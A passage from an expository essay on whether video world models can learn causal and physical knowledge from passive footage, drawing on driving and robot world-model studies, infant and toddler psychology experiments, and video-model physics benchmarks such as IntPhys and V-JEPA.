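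The simulated clips made the model follow instructions better even for ordinary driving. In a test on real roads, the measured difference between the requested path and the path in the generated video fell from 1.18 to 0.86; real footage scores 0.58. Yang and colleagues also had the model choose between two driving programs in 300 situations where one failed and the other succeeded. Its choices led to a driving score of 74.1 with the simulated clips and 69.7 without them. Always choosing correctly would have scored 94.2.

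The evidence is weaker for dangerous manoeuvres on real roads. Human judges preferred ReSim's videos for realism and for following the requested path, but they had no footage of the same car actually making the manoeuvre. A viewer can easily spot a car that doesn't follow its steering, but would find it much harder to tell whether a skidding car should have stopped two metres earlier. Researchers also can't learn how often real drivers yield from random steering in a simulator, because the other drivers there are programmed.

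Deliberate mistakes on a robot can be more informative. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of successful robot tasks and altered the movements from a chosen moment onwards, for example by weakening the grip or letting go early. They ran the altered movements to see which ones failed, then trained existing world models on the results. Before this training, a model wrongly predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 failed attempts in simulation. Afterwards, it did so for 30 to 43 per cent, depending on the training run. In tests with a real arm moving a cup, the share of failures wrongly predicted as successes fell from 90 to 33 per cent.

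The altered recordings worked much better than the same number of ordinary failures. After training on the altered recordings, the model predicted a value 0.124 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones, compared with 0.014 higher after training on ordinary failures. This is probably because each altered attempt starts from the same situation as a successful one, so the model can learn which change in movement affected the outcome. The researchers also chose the alterations themselves, so no hidden feature of the scene could have prompted them. But that makes the data a set of experiments with recorded actions rather than passive video.

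But the repair did not work consistently. In one run, the model wrongly marked 38 per cent of successful attempts as failures, up from 31 per cent. On one set of tasks for which Xu and colleagues had added no altered recordings, the model still couldn't tell success from failure.

Some of the people in passive video are clumsy. Suppose one driver in five on the slip road is a learner who can't read the glance and merges at random half the time. The share of filmed merges in which the other car yields then drops from 95 to 86 per cent, still far from the correct 50. Counting only the learners' merges would give the right answer, but we'd need to know which drivers were learners, perhaps from the plates on their cars. We'd also have to assume that other drivers don't treat learners differently, and they probably do.

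### Learning from crashes

Some of the missing outcomes do reach the internet, because dashboard cameras happen to record crashes and people upload the videos. This footage is valuable because nobody should stage crashes on real roads. Even a few hundred crash videos could help a model predict collisions, and the planner's guardrail penalties depend on those predictions. Researchers have started to address the shortage of crash footage. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025) generates realistic crash videos, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) takes its title from the tendency of records to include mainly those who came through safely.

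Crash footage has the opposite selection problem. Suppose merging into a tight gap causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, and people upload every crash but only one in 500 uneventful merges. Then 1,000 attempts produce one crash video and about two ordinary ones, so a risk of 0.1 per cent looks like 33 per cent. The uploads may still show that tight gaps are riskier than wide ones, as long as the decision to upload depends only on whether there was a crash. To work out the actual risk, researchers need to know how many uneventful merges went unrecorded, which they could estimate from sources such as traffic counts and police records.

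Hidden causes affect crash videos too. Many of the drivers may have been drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a camera facing the road won't show it. An attentive robot making the same merge could be much safer than the videos suggest, or more dangerous if it lacks a skill the drivers had.

Crash datasets also cover a limited range of situations. *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tries to make up for this by generating more driving scenes, but only ones without accidents. According to the paper, this is because researchers don't yet fully understand which visual cues distinguish scenes that lead to an accident.

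In principle, a few experiments can resolve what recordings leave uncertain. For a family of two-action problems similar to the choice between the lift and the stairs, Yu proves that a single informative trial is enough to avoid the loss that recordings alone can't rule out. On the slip road, ten merges at random moments would probably be enough to distinguish a 95 per cent chance of yielding from a 50 per cent one, but if the true chance were 50 per cent, about five of those merges would be in front of a car that wasn't going to yield.

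## Do young children turn what they have watched into action?

People who expect machines to learn from video often point to children. When LeCun compares a four-year-old with a language model, he assumes that children learn much of what they know about gravity and motion by watching. Psychologists have spent decades testing what infants expect to happen in front of them. Some have also tested a skill closer to planning, whether toddlers can use what they have watched to make something happen, and toddlers are much less reliable at this than at anticipating events.

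### What a long look means

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches a scene until it becomes familiar, then sees either a possible outcome or an impossible one. If infants look longer at the impossible outcome, psychologists infer that they expected something else. (Researchers now give video models a version of this test, with prediction error in place of looking time.)

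The best-known test of object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, uses a screen that swings like a drawbridge. Infants first watch the screen swing through 180 degrees, from flat on the table to flat on the other side. An experimenter then puts a box in its path. In the possible outcome, the screen hides the box and stops against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible one, it swings the full 180, as if the box had vanished. According to Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, Renée Baillargeon found in 1987 that infants as young as three and a half months looked longer at the impossible swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times.

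*To have and to hold* (Perry, 2015) describes a similar test of solidity, in which a ball rolls behind a screen towards a barrier. Infants of three to four months look longer if the barrier fails to stop the ball.

Critics doubt that a long look always means surprise. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, review a repeat of the drawbridge test in which some infants first got used to the 120-degree swing instead. The infants again looked longer at the impossible event, but they also looked longer at any 180-degree swing and at any event with a box. The impossible event has both, so the infants may have just liked big movements and boxes.

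Pätzold and Liszkowski tried to avoid this problem by measuring infants' pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort as well as in dim light. In their videos, a toy moved into an open doorway and either stopped there or carried on out of sight. The door closed for two seconds, then opened again. The most important comparison was between videos in which the door opened on an empty doorway. The infants saw the same picture whether the toy had stopped or carried on, but it should have been there only if it had stopped.

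Among 19 infants aged 18 months, pupils were wider when the toy had vanished than when it had left in plain view, but this was not the case among 28 infants aged 10 months. The direct comparison of the two groups was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so these results don't establish that infants start keeping track of hidden objects between those ages. Even the older infants showed no surprise when a toy appeared in a doorway that should have been empty.

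Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, tested whether the pupils of infants aged 9 to 10 months respond differently to expected and unexpected outcomes. The four kinds of event involved people's actions, objects holding together, numbers of objects, and solidity. They tested 65 infants but could use data from only 21, partly because most of the infants also wore a cap of electrodes, which may have made them fussy. On average, the infants' pupils did not respond differently to the two kinds of outcome.

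Michel and colleagues then analysed the data in 3,058 different ways, and 93 per cent of the analyses found no significant difference. The other 205 did, compared with an average of 151 when the researchers shuffled the labels, so they can't all be put down to chance and there may be a faint effect. The same pictures had produced a measurable brain response in a partly overlapping group of infants. The study is therefore stronger evidence against pupils as a measure at this age than against the infants' knowledge.

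At least some of the early findings are probably real, since brain recordings and other methods often agree with looking times. But even if all of them are right, a long look shows only that an infant predicted one outcome and saw another. This is what Pearl calls seeing, and it does not show whether the infant knows what pushing the ball or moving the barrier would do.

### Looking right and reaching wrong

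Children often seem to know less about hidden objects when they have to act on that knowledge. Perry cites an experiment in which a ball rolled behind a panel of doors and stopped at a barrier. The barrier's position indicated which door hid the ball, but two-year-olds often opened the wrong one and tended to reach for the same door wherever the barrier was. These children were about 20 months older than the infants who stared when a ball passed a barrier.

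Perry and two colleagues found that training could improve the two-year-olds' search, so the earlier failures may not mean that the infants never understood solidity. The researchers kept the barrier in one place and moved the ramp, so that the correct door was always straight in front of the child. After this practice, the children found the ball in the standard task too. Part of their difficulty seems to have been keeping track of places relative to their own bodies. Perry thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a child simply "has" a piece of knowledge, because what the child can do with it depends on the task.

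Jean Piaget described a related mistake in younger infants. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and a nine-month-old finds it each time. When the experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, the infant often reaches for A again. Piaget blamed a weak grasp of object permanence. That can't be the whole explanation, because infants also make the mistake when the toy at B is uncovered.

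The adult's behaviour may partly cause the error. Dunn and Bremner describe a study in which 81 per cent of infants made the error when the experimenter smiled and talked to them, but only 41 per cent did when the toys moved without a visible person. They note that the lower rate is close to what random searching would produce. In their own experiment with 48 infants, few searched in the wrong place if the experimenter looked at B. Infants may take the repeated hiding as a lesson about where toys belong, and follow it too closely.

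These results fit two explanations. Children may know what would happen but find it hard to plan a reach, remember a place and suppress a habit all at once. Or the knowledge behind their predictions may be a kind they can't yet use to guide action. Search tasks can't easily separate the two explanations.

### A block, a wire and a toy aeroplane

*Just do it?* (Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues, 2010) begins with a thought experiment by the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. An ape sees the wind shake a branch, and fruit falls. Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astonished if the ape shook the branch itself, having seen only the wind do it. Bonawitz and colleagues set up a similar situation for children.

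1. A child watched a large stage on which a block slid along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a second block, the base. A toy aeroplane, joined to the base by a bright orange wire, immediately lit up and spun. This happened four times.
2. On the next trial, the block touched the base but the plane stayed off. If the child looked at the plane anyway, the child had learned to predict it.
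3. The experimenter handed over the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" The child had a minute to play.
4. If the child didn't push the block to the base, the experimenter slid it most of the way there, gave it back and let the child try again.
5. The plane never spun for the child. The researchers recorded whether the child looked up at it after bringing the blocks together, as somebody would who expected it to start.

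Toddlers averaging 24 months old learned the prediction as well as children who were nearly four. In each group, 16 of 18 looked at the plane in step 2. But when their turn came, 10 of the 16 older children pushed the block to the base without help, and none of the 16 toddlers did. After the experimenter's hint, 14 toddlers made the push, but none of them looked up at the plane, while 14 of the 16 older children did.

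The toddlers weren't afraid of the block, since they banged it and slid it about. They also wanted the plane to spin. When the researchers showed them afterwards that the block could start it, they pushed the block again and again.

In further experiments, Bonawitz and colleagues changed what the toddlers saw or heard beforehand.

| What happened before the toddler's turn | Looked at the plane after their own push |
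|---|---|
| Block moved by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The same, without the trial in which the plane stayed off | 1 of 14 |
| Experimenter's hand moved the block | 13 of 16 |
| Block moved by itself, then once with the experimenter's hand on it | 9 of 16 |
| Block moved by itself, with the plane fixed directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
| Block moved by itself, and the experimenter said "the block can make it go" | 8 of 16 |
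| The same, but with different words for the request ("Can you turn on the toy?") | 10 of 16 |
| Block moved by itself, with neutral comments such as "See the block?" | 1 of 16 |

Adding a person, direct contact or a few causal words was enough for at least half of the toddlers to act on what they had watched. The fourth row is the most surprising because the plane did not spin on the one trial with a hand, so those toddlers never saw anybody succeed. They had learned from the moving block what to expect, and seeing a hand on it apparently suggested to them that they could move it on purpose.

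The last row distinguishes toddlers who only pushed the block from those who also expected the push to do something. Six of the toddlers who heard neutral comments pushed the block to the base without a hint, probably because the experimenter kept drawing attention to it, but only one of them looked up to see if the push had worked. Counting only the pushes would overestimate what these toddlers understood.

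Comparisons between rows need some caution because Bonawitz and colleagues ran the experiments one after another and did not randomly assign children to them. The failure also isn't universal. In an earlier study they cite, 14-month-olds watched a cloth move by itself and carry a toy along, then pushed the cloth themselves. Those toddlers could see the cloth act on the toy the whole time.

### Is acting simply harder?

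Perhaps the toddlers saw the block as a cause but forgot this because of the demands of handling it. *Mind the Gap*, by Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), tests this possibility with 248 toddlers who only had to watch.

The stage was almost the same, but a screen now hid the place where the block would meet the base. After the block went behind the screen, the plane either spun or stayed still. The experimenter then removed the screen to show the block either touching the base or well short of it. A toddler who thinks that contact starts the plane should find two of the four possible endings odd, the one where the plane spins though the block stopped short and the one where it stays still though the block touched the base.

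When the block started moving in full view with nobody near it, the toddlers looked about equally long whether there was contact or a gap. When it came out from behind a barrier already moving, so that somebody might have pushed it, they looked longer at both odd endings. A second experiment confirmed that they had imagined a person. The researchers removed the barrier to show a hand behind it, and toddlers looked at the hand for 18 seconds if the block had started by itself, but for only 10 seconds if it had come out already moving.

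Telling toddlers that the block could cause the effect worked the same way as showing a person start the block. They looked longer at the odd endings when the experimenter said "The block can make it go", even though the block started by itself, but not when she said "Here's my block".

This is fairly good evidence that toddlers' difficulty is not only in carrying out the action. It relies on looking times, but the usual objection, that children may just be looking at what they like, is weaker here. A liking for spinning planes or for gaps can't explain why toddlers looked longer at a gap when the plane spun and longer at contact when it didn't. However, the difference between the two conditions was only just significant in the first experiment (p = 0.044), although the experiment with words showed the same pattern more clearly.

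### The puppet that laughed

There is more than one possible reason why a hand, direct contact and causal words help toddlers act on what they have watched. One possibility is that toddlers keep their knowledge of what follows what separate from their knowledge of what their actions can do, and need help to connect the two. Another is that they can connect them but don't believe that a block could operate a plane through a wire, in which nothing visibly moves.

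In *Giving the Giggles*, Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012) tested this by keeping the self-moving block but replacing the plane with a puppet that laughed when the block reached the base. People often react to things they aren't touching, so a toddler doesn't need to understand how a wire works to believe that a block might make a puppet laugh.

| Version | Looked at the plane or puppet after their own push |
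|---|---|
| Plane spins | 5 of 15 |
| Puppet laughs | 15 of 15 |
| Plane spins, and a laughing puppet watches the show with the child | 6 of 15 |
| Puppet laughs, but wears a blindfold and sits behind a wall | 5 of 15 |

Every toddler who pushed the block looked to see whether the puppet would laugh. Excitement doesn't explain this, because having a laughing puppet in the audience hardly helped toddlers with the plane. The blindfold is an even better control, because toddlers had seen the same sequence of events. A blindfolded puppet has no reason to laugh at a block it can't see, and most toddlers didn't expect it to.

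Muentener and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds do have a concept of cause that links prediction with action, but apply it only where they can see how the cause might work. That reading of the puppet results seems right to me. Toddlers' failure on the plane task also looks less absolute now, because a third of them in this study passed the version that none had passed in the first experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues.

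Toddlers don't always need to see a person cause an event before they act on it, either. Muentener and Schulz (2014), in *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, showed two-year-olds a box with a light that flashed, either by itself or just after an adult touched the box. They then uncovered a button, joined to the box by a rod, that the toddlers had never seen anyone press. Given half a minute to play, 13 of 16 pressed the button if the light had flashed by itself, compared with 6 of 16 if the adult seemed to have caused the flash. The unexplained event led them to look for a cause. But they already knew what buttons are for, and the study doesn't show whether they would have tried something less familiar.

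### Learning by watching people

Most of what toddlers watch involves people, and they do well at turning what they see people do into action. *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2015) tested whether toddlers could learn from an adult whose actions only sometimes worked. The adult placed one of two objects on a box, and a machine 30 cm away released a marble 4 times in 6 for one object and 2 times in 6 for the other. The adult never used causal words, and nothing visibly connected the box to the machine.

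When the toddlers could choose, 23 of 32 put the better object on the box first. They couldn't have done this by copying the adult, who had used both objects equally often. In a second experiment, both objects produced four marbles, but one took 6 attempts and the other 12, and 22 of 32 toddlers chose the more reliable one. They may not have compared success rates, because the cruder rule of avoiding the object that failed more often (8 times against 2) leads to the same choice.

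In an earlier, simpler study by the same three researchers (2012), one object always worked and the other never did. Two-year-olds chose the working object and looked towards the marble machine before anything came out, a sign of expectation that was missing with the plane.

These experiments come close to learning from passive video of people, but with important differences. The toddlers had already had a turn with two warm-up objects on the same box, so they knew that their own actions could produce marbles. The adult was also in the room, made eye contact and spoke to them in the voice people use with infants. A recording might not work as well. The title of *For 19-Month-Olds, What Happens On-Screen Stays On-Screen* (2021) suggests that toddlers may not connect what they see on a screen with the room around them.

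The adult was also unusual in that she used each object a fixed number of times, in an order set in advance, so nothing about the machine influenced her choice. The toddlers therefore saw the same success rate they would get by using the objects themselves. If the adult had instead used each object when she knew it would work, like the drivers merging from the slip road, the toddlers would have seen both objects succeed nearly every time.

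Watching a person isn't enough for young children to learn some things. Perry describes an experiment in which two-year-olds learned a name for a new object and moved it up and down. They then extended the name to objects that were long in the vertical direction. Children who only watched the experimenter move it did not do so consistently.

### From toddlers to video models

A network may not share the toddlers' limitations or their many months of practice at grasping, dropping and pushing things, so their behaviour at most suggests what to test for. It does show that a learner with both eyes and hands can predict events well without using those predictions to act. A video model's accuracy at predicting what comes next therefore can't replace a test of what it predicts about imposed actions.

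A planner is likely to make different mistakes, though. With an action-conditioned model, it scores every candidate action it is given, so it wouldn't overlook the push as the toddlers did. It is more likely to overestimate the push's effect. The block had no effect on the plane. A hidden assistant moved the block with a lever and started the plane with a button, much as the controller in the basement ran both the lamp and the door. A model trained on film of the stage could wrongly predict that a robot's push would make the plane spin. The four-year-olds made this mistake too, but trying the block was a sensible way for them to find out, because being wrong meant only a wasted glance at a toy. A robot can't test every suspected cause with so little to lose.

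Animals can sometimes distinguish between observing an event and causing it. Bonawitz and colleagues mention an experiment in which rats learned that a light came before both a tone and food. The rats expected food when they heard the tone, but not when they had produced it themselves by pressing a lever. One interpretation is that the rats treated their own press as an intervention, do(tone), which gave them no evidence that the light had come on. Other researchers dispute this interpretation.

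The toddlers' results also suggest that video of people acting on objects might teach a model more about causes than the same amount of video of objects moving by themselves. Toddlers may benefit from watching people because they already expect people to have goals, and a network has no such expectation until it learns one. But such video could also help a network, because a hand can move a cup when it would otherwise have stayed still, which separates the cup's movement from its usual causes. The benefit would be largest where the people on film don't know what will happen, as when somebody fiddles with an unfamiliar gadget. One could test this by training two models on equal amounts of video, one with people handling objects and one without, and comparing their predictions for pushes that a robot then carries out.

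Causal words may be useful for a simpler reason. When somebody who is supposed to know says "The block can make it go," they supply the kind of causal assumption that images can't. Much internet video has a soundtrack, and a narrator might explain that the lamp's circuit opens the door, which a model could not establish from even a year of silent film. The narrator might also be wrong, as the experimenter with the block was.

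## Do children learn what is dangerous by watching or by moving?

An infant who misjudges a staircase can be badly hurt, unlike a toddler who misjudges a toy block. Psychologists have studied for decades how infants come to avoid falls, and most agree that moving around is very important. They disagree about what infants learn from moving, and whether they could learn some of it by watching.

### Seeing a drop and being wary of it

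The classic test is the visual cliff, a large table with a transparent top. A patterned surface lies directly beneath one half of the top and about 1.2 metres lower beneath the other, so an infant who crawls toward the deep side seems to be heading over an edge.

Infants can see a drop before they start to avoid it. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of six-month-olds who couldn't yet crawl. When researchers lowered them towards the table, they stretched out their arms to meet the shallow side but not the deep one. They could evidently tell the two apart, but they landed happily on their bellies over the deep side.

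Wariness usually appears within weeks of starting to crawl. To separate the effect of crawling experience from that of age, researchers tested infants aged 7.5 to 8.5 months. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) reports that 35 per cent of those with about 11 days of crawling experience avoided the deep side, compared with 65 per cent of those with about 41 days.

Infants who crawl early may differ in other ways, so researchers also gave some infants who couldn't crawl a small motorised cart that the infants drove by pulling a joystick. These infants' heart rates later differed more between the deep and shallow sides than those of infants without a cart. They also swayed more in a "moving room", where the side walls slide past a seated infant. Anderson and colleagues think this sensitivity to moving surroundings explains the wariness. Infants who move around learn to keep steady by the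 way nearby surfaces stream past at the edges of vision. At a drop-off, no nearby surfaces stream past, so the infants feel unsteady.

Carried infants also see the scenery stream past, but they may be facing in any direction, so what they see has no regular relation to the movement. Still, infants can become wary without self-propelled movement. Some infants without carts responded strongly to the moving walls, and they tended to show signs of wariness too.

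### A gap that is safe sitting and impossible crawling

The safety glass over the visual cliff makes infants' behavior hard to interpret. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) discusses a well-known study in which none of 17 infants crossed while their mothers looked frightened. But 11 of them went over the edge before retreating, and they would have fallen without the glass.

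Adolph removed the glass and had an experimenter follow each infant, ready to catch. She also stopped assuming that a drop of a given size was equally risky for everyone. In her experiment with gaps, infants leaned out to reach a toy across a space between two platforms. After each success, she widened the gap by 6 cm. After a fall or a refusal, she presented the same gap again, then an easy one, then one 4 cm smaller than the repeated gap. She continued until she found the largest gap the infant could manage at least two times in three. She then tested gaps up to 18 cm wider than that limit, and one of 90 cm.

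Nineteen nine-month-olds did this both sitting, which they had practised for months, and crawling, which was newer to them.

| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 104 days | 45 days |
| Largest manageable gap, average | 26.6 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Largest manageable gap, range | 20–32 cm | 2–18 cm |
| Falls, as a share of trials with risky gaps | 19% | 61% |

Every infant could manage a 20 cm gap while sitting, but none could while crawling, so a picture of the gap alone would not show whether it was dangerous.

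The infants judged their limits well when sitting and badly when crawling. Six of the 19 never refused a gap while crawling, even the 90 cm one. Trust that the experimenter would catch them doesn't explain the difference, because it should have made them just as reckless when sitting. Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 more infants, and eight of them fell into the 90 cm gap when crawling but not when sitting.

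Infants learned surprisingly little from falling. Those who fell on their first attempt at a gap and immediately faced the same gap again tried it again 88 per cent of the time. Good judgement was associated with uneventful everyday practice at keeping balance. An adult caught the infants when they fell, though, and they might learn more from a painful fall.

Adolph had found a similar pattern on slopes, in a study that followed infants from their first weeks of crawling into walking. New crawlers went headfirst down slopes that were far too steep for them. After some weeks, they crawled down the safe slopes and slid down or avoided the rest. When the same infants began to walk, they walked straight down slopes they had recently refused to crawl down, and they took just as long to learn caution the second time. Infants who had never practised on the laboratory slopes did as well as those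 tested on them repeatedly.

New walkers can make extreme mistakes. Karasik and colleagues cite studies in which 12-month-olds who had just started walking stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75 per cent of trials and a 90 cm drop on 50 per cent while their mothers encouraged them. When their mothers told them to stop, they still went down the steep slope more than half the time.

Experienced walkers of 18 months followed their mothers' advice on slopes near the limit of their ability and ignored it on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly too steep. When they wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they also followed the advice on shallow slopes. They apparently noticed that their ability had changed. They needed to know roughly where their own limit was to tell when advice would help.

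### Does crawling teach walkers anything?

Adolph concludes that infants must relearn balance in each new posture. Other researchers have found signs that some caution carries over from one posture to the next. In a 2005 study by Witherington and colleagues, new walkers avoided the visual cliff more consistently than experienced crawlers of the same age.

Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers on a platform 75 cm high, with a bare drop at one end and a tub of water at the other. A harness protected the infants in place of glass or a hovering experimenter, and each infant faced each edge only once. Walkers' avoidance was associated with how long they had crawled, not how long they had walked. This doesn't fit the idea that judgement is specific to one posture, which predicts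 that the walkers with the most walking experience would be the most careful.

This is a correlation, and the walkers had been walking for less than two months on average, so their experience varied little, which made an effect harder to detect. It could also matter that Adolph's infants made many attempts with an adult beside them, while Burnay and colleagues measured a first encounter, which is closer to a real accident. Both results could be right if crawling leaves infants with some general caution about edges but they still need practice walking to judge their new limits. But that doesn't fully explain why new walkers step off a 90 cm drop, which takes no fine judgement to recognise as too high.

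### Two kittens with the same view

None of these studies matched what the moving and non-moving infants saw. Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to do this with kittens in 1963. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how they reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked and, through a linkage, pulled along another that couldn't walk by itself, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, the walking kittens could tell the deep side of a visual cliff from the shallow side, but the passive ones showed no sign that they could.

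Hein and colleagues tested whether the ride had just made the passive kittens timid or sluggish by letting kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. One group suspected that the passive kittens had been bored, and let some of them watch toy cars race round a track. These kittens still couldn't walk around, but they passed the cliff test. So did kittens that could start their own cart by lifting their heads. Bermejo and colleagues think the result probably depended on attention rather than walking.

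Attention may also explain an odd result with human infants. Anderson and colleagues report that 8.5-month-olds who crawled on hands and knees were much better at finding hidden objects than those who couldn't crawl. Infants who dragged themselves on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't crawl, perhaps because moving took so much effort that they had little attention left for their surroundings.

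Even the original carousel result can be read in two ways. The passive kittens may have failed to see the drop, or, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, they may have seen it and lacked only a connection between what they saw and how to move their legs. The second reading fits LeCun's view of why a video model needs some interaction.

### Mittens that catch toys

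Researchers have also tried letting infants act on objects earlier than usual. Three-month-olds can rarely grasp a toy, so Needham and colleagues dressed them in Velcro mittens that picked up Velcro-covered toys on contact. After practicing for ten minutes a day for two weeks, trained infants made seven reaches in four minutes, while untrained infants made five.

A later study added a group of infants who only watched while a parent moved a toy and touched it to their hands. The share of time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12 to 30 per cent in the sticky mittens group and from 5 to 12 per cent in the watching group. The mittens group was already reaching more than twice as much before the training, which weakens the evidence that acting teaches what watching doesn't. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) reviewed the research in *The sticky mittens paradigm* and found only five independent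 datasets on reaching and grasping. Two showed an immediate benefit, one showed a benefit two months later on a different measure, and two showed none.

Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) then tested 96 Swedish infants for *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, after publishing their predictions and methods. They randomly assigned 32 infants to each group and counted how many trials included a reach.

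| Group | Reaches before | Reaches two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | 83 | 124 |
| Watching a parent move the toy | 74 | 114 |
| No training | 84 | 133 |

All three groups improved by similar amounts, presumably because they were two weeks older. Motion sensors on the infants' fingers showed no benefit from the mittens either.

This counts against one brief training method, but not against learning from action in general. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* (Williams and Corbetta, 2016) reports a study of 35 infants. One group had a toy that moved and made a sound only when they touched it. After two weeks, these infants touched the toy more than infants whose toy moved all the time. The infants whose toy moved all the time did no better than an untrained group. Each group had only 11 to 13 infants, and the untrained infants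 came from an earlier study that used different toys.

Van den Berg and Gredebäck find stronger evidence that the mittens change how infants interpret other people. After training, three-month-olds looked longer when a person reached for a new toy than when the person reached for the old toy in a new place, as if they understood which toy the person wanted. Infants who had only watched didn't show this difference. So moving may help infants learn from watching, even if the mittens don't reliably improve their reaching.

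### Danger to somebody else

By about their first birthday, infants seem to recognise when others' actions are dangerous. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), Liu, Pepe and colleagues showed infants a cartoon character that jumped over trenches and never fell. When the character could choose between a deep trench and a shallow one, 13-month-olds looked for an average of 26.5 seconds if it jumped the deep one and 21.6 seconds if it jumped the shallow one. The jumps were identical, so the infants must have been responding to the depth, and they apparently expected the character to choose the safer route.

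The infants had earlier seen a ball shatter at the bottom of deep trenches, which might have taught them that deep trenches are dangerous. But infants of 12 to 15 months responded the same way after seeing a soft ball that regained its shape. Ten-month-olds did so in one experiment but not in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to walk may explain the difference between the age groups, although memory and planning also improve at that age.

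They offer two accounts of what the infants know. Infants may simply subtract something for danger from the value of any action near a deep drop. Or they may consider what could happen:

value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × value of outcome − effort

The sum includes all the possible outcomes, even a fall that never occurs in the cartoon. A planner has to make the same calculation but replace action with do(action).

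The formula helps separate two kinds of knowledge about danger. Liu and colleagues varied how bad a fall would be and kept the jump the same. Kretch and Adolph studied toddlers deciding whether to cross bridges over small and large drops. According to the British Psychological Society, the toddlers avoided falls regardless of height. But they did consider depth when choosing another way down. If a bridge was too narrow, they would climb into the small drop but not the large one.

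Children can learn how bad a long fall is partly by watching, since it is bad for nearly everyone. But the chance of falling depends on the body making the attempt, and it can change sharply over a short distance. For Adolph's sitting infants, the chance rose from 4 per cent at their own limit to 93 per cent 12 cm beyond it. One crawler's limit was 2 cm, so it would have been dangerous for that infant to rely on film of the others, which would have shown crawlers managing gaps of about 10 cm on average. Robots also differ in what they can manage, which is one reason engineers add recordings of the robot's own movements.

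### How far the comparison goes

No study of infants isolates learning from passive video because even newborns choose where to look, as Dupoux and colleagues point out. Van den Berg and Gredebäck note that fetuses already make goal-directed hand movements at 22 weeks of gestation. The kittens that watched toy cars weren't passive either, since they could turn their heads and eyes to follow the cars. Their success shows that an animal can learn about depth without walking, but not that it could do so from a recording someone else made.

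Infants may also start with expectations that a network lacks. Chicks and goats avoid a large drop without any experience of one, so evolution can supply some caution. Human infants take longer to become wary of drops, but they may still inherit a readiness to learn about heights. If they become wary because they feel unsteady at an edge, a network that doesn't have to balance can't learn caution in the same way.

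A video model can be trained on far more falls than any child sees. Engineers can also measure a robot's weight, reach and motor strength and give the model those figures, so it doesn't have to learn them all through movement. They would have to update the figures as grippers wear and loads change. Infants make similar adjustments within each posture, since their judgement keeps improving even though their bodies and skills change from week to week.

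## What do current video models know about physics?

Researchers test video models much as they test infants, but they measure prediction error instead of looking time. A model passes if its error is larger for the impossible version of an event than for the possible one. Many papers call this error "surprise", although it is only a distance between two lists of numbers.

The error means little on its own, because a fast ball is harder to predict than a slow one. The two versions therefore have to match in everything except the impossible part. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, managed this by cutting up possible clips and rejoining the pieces. In one of their scenes, a ball rolls past two pillars:

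| Clip | Ball visible outside the pillars | Ball visible between the pillars | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |

The two possible clips contain the same frames as the two impossible ones. A network whose error depends only on whether a ball is in view would therefore have the same total error on both pairs.

Their network, PLATO, learned by predicting the next frame of simulated videos. Its error was higher on the impossible pair of videos 66 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the physical principle. Training on 28 hours of video was enough for good results. But the researchers also gave PLATO the outline of every object and labels showing which object was which from frame to frame, which ordinary video doesn't provide. Versions that didn't treat objects separately beat chance on only two of the five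 principles.

### Predicting features or pixels

Three years later, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results without that help. The researchers tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In training, V-JEPA receives videos with large blocks missing and predicts a learned summary of the missing parts, often called features. In the test, it predicts the features of the next few frames, and the researchers compare its predictions with the features of the real frames.

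V-JEPA, which predicts missing features of a video, made larger errors on the impossible clip than on the possible one in 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a benchmark of simple simulated scenes. On two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel, it did so in 66 and 62 per cent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels instead of features, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

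This fits the view of LeCun, a co-author, that models shouldn't try to predict every detail. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent on every principle in IntPhys, which also counts against the idea that a learner needs built-in knowledge of objects.

Newer evidence is more favourable to pixel prediction. In *IntPhys 2*, a follow-up benchmark, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) reported that Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1 scored 85.4 per cent on the original IntPhys, compared with 87.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2. They class Cosmos-Predict1 as a pixel predictor because its features are meant for reconstructing images.

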